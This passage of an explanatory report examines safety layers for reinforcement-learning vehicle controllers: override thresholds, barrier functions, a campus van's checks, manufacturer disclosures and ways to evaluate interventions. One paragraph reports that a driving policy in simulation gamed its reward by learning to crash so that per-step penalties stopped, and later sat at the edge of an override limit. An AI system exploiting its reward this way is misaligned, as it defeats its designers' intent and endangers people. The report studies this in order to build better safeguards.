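The policy chose the cruise control's speed setting and one of its three gap settings, equivalent to headways of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. Its input showed whether there was a car within about 80 metres ahead, but not the distance to it, so the cruise control had to keep a safe gap. The speed setting was only a maximum. If the policy set 60 mph behind a car travelling at 40 mph, the cruise control would still slow the vehicle to follow it.

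The program also limited the speed setting itself. It kept the policy's request between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, then limited the result to between 20 and 73 mph. The table shows this rule applied at five speeds.

| Average speed | Lowest possible setting | Highest possible setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 mph | 20 mph | 20 mph |
| 15 mph | 20 mph | 20 mph |
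| 30 mph | 20 mph | 35 mph |
| 50 mph | 35 mph | 55 mph |
| 70 mph | 55 mph | 73 mph |

Below 15 mph, the policy could change only the gap and not the speed setting, so the cruise control and the driver did nearly all of the driving.

Jang and colleagues added the first limit after drivers commented on the ride, and chose the 20 and 73 mph limits for safety. None of these limits involves distance, so the only distance thresholds were inside the cruise control, and the carmaker does not disclose how the cruise control works. For training, the consortium used a cruise-control model fitted to a Nissan Leaf and assumed that other cars behaved similarly.

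At 30 m/s, the three gap settings correspond to 36, 45 and 60 metres, all shorter than the 83 metres that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires with the parameters used earlier. Like ordinary cruise control, the system was not guaranteed to stop in time if the car ahead braked as hard as possible.

### The six-second override

An earlier version of the policy, which commanded acceleration, had an explicit threshold. With v as the ego vehicle's speed and u as the speed of the car ahead, both in m/s, the override braked at 3 m/s² whenever

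gap / (v × 34/30 + 1 − u) ≤ 6 seconds

This is a time to collision calculated with an exaggerated speed for the ego vehicle, so that the rule still works when both cars travel at the same speed. Jang and colleagues chose the exaggeration so that the minimum gap when both cars travel at 30 m/s is 30 metres, or one second of headway.

| Ego speed | Speed of car ahead | Gap at which the override brakes |
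| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 14 m |
| 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 22 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 30 m |
| 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 90 m |

The rule detects the close cut-in that ordinary time to collision misses, but it is cautious in some situations and too lenient in others. When the ego vehicle closes on a slower car at 10 m/s, the override brakes at 3 m/s² from 90 metres away, although about 0.6 m/s² would be enough. When both cars travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, braking at 3 m/s² prevents a collision only if the car ahead brakes at no more than 3.75 m/s². If that car brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle hits it at a closing speed of about 17 m/s, even if both cars start braking at the same moment.

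Jang and colleagues describe the override as a soft constraint that improved training in simulation. On the road, they relied on the cars' other safeguards.

In simulation, the policy also exploited its reward. The first version was penalised for fuel use and acceleration at every step, and it learned to crash, which avoided further penalties. Adding a penalty for crossing the override thresholds did not stop the crashes. They stopped after the researchers lengthened the training horizon, gave the policy a history of the speed of the car ahead, and based its reward on the fuel use of the cars behind as well as its own. The policy then kept the largest gap it could without triggering a separate override that closed overly long gaps. The researchers needed to add a small penalty for large gaps to move it away from that limit.

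### Drivers and system faults

*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) classes the cars as Level 2, so the driver must supervise the system at all times. The consortium's software controlled only speed, and drivers remained responsible for steering. The consortium trained 170 drivers in person, with up to 100 on the road at a time.

Many of the problems that week were system faults that a distance threshold would not detect. On Monday, when only five cars ran the learned policy, the cruise control responded late, the server supplied only default target speeds, and the speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car was stopped. The researchers added new limits on the setting the next day. On Wednesday the server was offline for about ten minutes, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all.

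The policy was supposed to operate only on the westbound carriageway. The first check tested whether the car's latitude was increasing, but small satellite-positioning errors made it fail when the car stood still in traffic. The final version compared the car's position with a map and took a vote over the last ten comparisons. This is a persistence rule like those in the previous sections, but here a short delay does little harm because the car's direction of travel rarely changes.

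### Flow results and safety results

Cameras along 4.2 miles of the road recorded about 600,000 vehicle trajectories each morning. Jang and colleagues found that vehicles close behind a controlled car varied less in speed and used less fuel than vehicles further back. They describe these findings as preliminary because the dataset is so large that further analysis could change them. The effect on fuel use is also hard to measure because nobody knows how the same traffic would have moved without the controlled cars, and traffic differed too much between days to compare them directly.

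These results concern traffic flow and fuel, not crashes or overrides. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, the consortium's account of the methodology, also gives reducing congestion as the aim. Even if no car had crashed, that would have been weak evidence of safety. One hundred cars driving for three hours on each of three mornings log at most 900 hours of driving. By the rule of three, no crashes in that time would be consistent with a rate as high as one every 300 hours.

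Near misses are more common than crashes and could have provided more information. The camera data include about 13 million measurements of the experiment's own cars, or roughly 150 hours of driving at the average recording rate. However, the positions are not accurate enough to calculate headway or time to collision. In the traffic analysis, the distance from a vehicle to the nearest controlled car could be wrong by up to 10 metres, while a headway of 1.2 seconds at 20 m/s is only 24 metres. The cars' own radar would be a better source.

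Smoothing traffic can also make a car drive much more slowly than the traffic around it, a risk that no forward-collision rule detects. *A Middle Way to Traffic Enlightenment* (Nice, Gunter and colleagues) argues that this difference in speed is itself a significant safety problem. In simulated free-flowing traffic, the policy designed for low speeds reduced average speed by 28% to 34%, depending on the version of the server's speed plan, so the consortium switched to a different policy above 60 mph. A layer could monitor the difference in speed as another safety KPI.

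### A guaranteed gap that did not hold

Gunter, Nice and colleagues at Vanderbilt University, a member of the consortium, tested a safety layer with a mathematical guarantee in live traffic. The layer in *Experimental testing of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle* used a barrier function to keep a minimum headway while supervising a conventional speed controller that was deliberately unsafe. In 1.9 hours of data, collected over two months and mostly on motorways, the car's radar recorded violations of the guaranteed headway.

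One cause was other cars cutting in. Another was an error in the vehicle model. According to Link Lab's *George Gunter*, a profile of the lead researcher, the layer assumed that the car would reach any requested acceleration at once. A real car takes time to respond, so a correction that is just enough in the model takes effect too late on the road.

In most of the simulations in earlier sections, the layer's rule held, but it was unclear whether obeying it prevented crashes. In the real-road test, this car violated its headway rule. A headway violation is not a crash, though, and cut-ins would break any headway rule, so a more useful measure of the layer is how far the headway fell and how quickly the car restored it.

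The same group has since tested a learned policy on a real vehicle, with a barrier function that could override it (Gunter, Bunting and colleagues, *Experimental Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Automated Vehicle Controller*, 2025).

### A campus van at 15 km/h

*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) transferred policies trained by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator to a full-size electric Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, without further training on the road. The software converts the front camera's image into an overhead map of the road, the format the policy learned from in simulation. The policy uses this map to choose steering and speed twenty times a second.

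The van's safety layer checks for both driving risk and system faults. The paper's text is inconsistent with its pseudocode on some of these checks.

| What the layer checks | Type | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed above 15 km/h | Driving risk | Limits speed |
| Steering angle changing too fast | Driving risk | Limits the change |
| More than 0.8 m from the lane centre | Driving risk | A "hard" limit in the text, full braking in the pseudocode |
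| Obstacle within a set radius | Driving risk | Full braking, in the pseudocode only |
| Invalid number from the policy | System fault | Full braking |
| Camera timeout or lost connection to the van's controls | System fault | Emergency braking, in the text only |
| Van outside the permitted area | Operating limit | Full braking |
| Emergency-stop button | Human command | Full braking |
| Driver turns the wheel | Human command | Releases control; the text also lists emergency braking |

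The fault checks are simple and don't require the software to interpret traffic. They can detect that the camera has stopped sending images, but not that the software has failed to recognise a pedestrian in a clear image. The obstacle check could help in that case, but the paper doesn't give its radius.

The speed cap is probably the most effective part of the layer. With a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², the van needs about 4 metres to stop from 15 km/h and about 14 metres from 35 km/h, the highest speed the policy can request. Many errors that would be dangerous on a motorway are easy for a safety driver to correct at 15 km/h.

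Huang and colleagues tested two policies on the van in 20 trials per scenario, all on one day. Both policies used the same safety layer but had different training rewards. DriveVLM-RL's reward included a network's judgement of hazards over several images, while VLM-RL's used a simpler comparison of single images. The table gives the number of successful trials.

| Scenario | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
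| --- | --- | --- |
| Following a car | 18 / 20 | 14 / 20 |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 / 20 | 5 / 20 |
| Stopping at a stop sign | 15 / 20 | 2 / 20 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 4 trials with DriveVLM-RL and 16 with VLM-RL. Even the better result is consistent with a true intervention rate between 6% and 44%. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the safety layer itself intervened, so the trials do not show whether it prevented anything. In at least 20 trials, the driver acted because the policy and the layer together had not dealt with the danger.

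The layer may have been active much of the time. When Huang and colleagues replayed recorded images through DriveVLM-RL, its speed commands averaged 32 to 34 km/h on a clear road and still averaged 30 km/h with a hazard such as a pedestrian near the stop sign. They caution that replaying single images only approximates real driving. But if the policy's commands were similar on the road, the 15 km/h cap was constantly overriding them and was partly responsible for the successful trials.

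The paper also includes a "transfer guarantee", which limits how much lower the policy's expected reward can be on the road than in simulation. It does not guarantee that the policy will avoid collisions. In simulation, on harder routes than those on campus, the policy with the full transfer method collided in 9 of 30 test drives and ran a red light in 13.

The bound is also very loose. One of its terms is 2Rd/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward per step, d measures how much real camera observations differ from simulated ones on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is the discount factor, 0.98 in training. This term equals 5,000Rd. The total discounted reward always lies between −50R and 50R, so any two totals differ by at most 100R. The bound therefore adds no information when d is above 0.02, and real and simulated images almost certainly differ by more than that.

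### What manufacturers disclose

Carmakers and robotaxi companies have far more road experience than these researchers, but they publish less about how their safety layers work.

NVIDIA calls its vehicle safety technology Halos. Its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a Level 2 system, runs a learned driving network alongside a conventional safety stack. When NVIDIA presented the design in January 2026, its chief executive described an evaluator that checks whether the learned plan is reliable enough to use and, if not, falls back on the conventional one. The presentation did not include the evaluator's threshold, how often it switches or how often it is wrong. NVIDIA has trained its Alpamayo driving models with reinforcement learning, but that does not establish how much of the software in customers' cars was trained this way.

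Waymo, which operates driverless robotaxis, described a similar division in December 2025. A learned model generates a path, and a separate layer in the car validates it before the car follows it. Waymo trains the model partly by reinforcement learning in simulation. It publishes detailed crash statistics for its fleet, but its description of the validation layer included no thresholds, rejection rates or failure rates.

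BMW introduced a Level 3 system in Germany in 2024 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when asked. BMW's launch material did not mention reinforcement learning or give intervention rates. Some minimum requirements for such systems are public, however, because they come from UN Regulation 157. At 60 km/h, for example, the car must normally keep a headway of at least 1.6 seconds. It must also avoid hitting a car that cuts in if the time to collision, when that car enters the lane, is more than

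closing speed / 12 + 0.35 seconds

with the closing speed in m/s. The 12 is twice an assumed braking rate of 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. The regulation sets a minimum for the whole car, whatever its internal design, so it does not reveal BMW's own thresholds or how often they trigger.

### Why a crash record cannot isolate the layer

A fleet's crash record measures the combined effect of the policy, the safety layer, the sensors, the choice of roads and any human supervision. This combined effect matters most to passengers and regulators, but very different safety layers can produce the same record, as in this invented example of crashes per million kilometres.

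| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes the policy would have alone | 10 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes the layer prevents | 9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Crashes the layer causes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Crashes on record | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The safety layer is essential in Fleet A, useless in Fleet B and harmful in Fleet C. The harm in Fleet C is perhaps because the layer brakes needlessly in front of other cars. Anyone planning to retrain the policy or relax the thresholds would need to know which case applies.

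The direct way to test a safety layer is to drive with and without it, but this is slow and potentially dangerous. If the layer halved the crash rate from 2 to 1 per million kilometres, a tester would need to drive about 24 million kilometres in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The van trials instead compared two policies with the same layer, so the large difference in results at the stop sign is evidence about the policies and can't be used to measure the layer's contribution.

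### Logs, replays and shared failures

A useful intervention log would record the policy's proposed action, the action the car executed, each safety KPI and its threshold, and what happened next. It should also include the software version, because retraining can change how well a monitor works, as described in the previous section. Developers also need to record crashes and near misses in which the layer did not intervene, because a log of interventions alone leaves out the dangers it missed.

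The log records how often the layer intervened, but not whether each intervention was necessary. Developers can check this by recreating a random sample of interventions in a simulator and letting the policy's original action continue. If 60 of 300 sampled cases end in a crash, the share across all interventions is probably between 16% and 25%. This takes far less effort than driving millions of kilometres without the layer.

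The results of such replays depend on how the simulated road users react. If the driver behind brakes later in the simulator than in reality, the replay will contain crashes that would not have happened. Developers can check for this by replaying moments when the layer did not intervene and comparing the results with what happened on the road. They can also run the layer in "shadow mode", where it records what it would have done but cannot control the car. This is a safe way to measure false alarms when a human driver is supervising.

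The last thing to measure is how often the policy and the layer miss the same hazard. Suppose each misses one hazard in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss one hazard in a million. But if 5% of the policy's misses come from a fault that also makes the layer miss, such as glare on a shared camera, both miss about one hazard in 20,000, or 50 times as many.

The campus van has this weakness because its pseudocode calculates the distance from the lane centre using the same camera-based map that the policy receives. In a comparison of 200 simulated images, the lane markings on that map overlapped the true ones by less than 1%, although it showed the road surface more accurately. The van also carries three laser scanners and a radar, which could provide an independent check. To measure the shared risk, developers can disable or degrade one sensor at a time in a simulator or on a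 closed track, and record whether the layer still detects the hazards that the policy misses.
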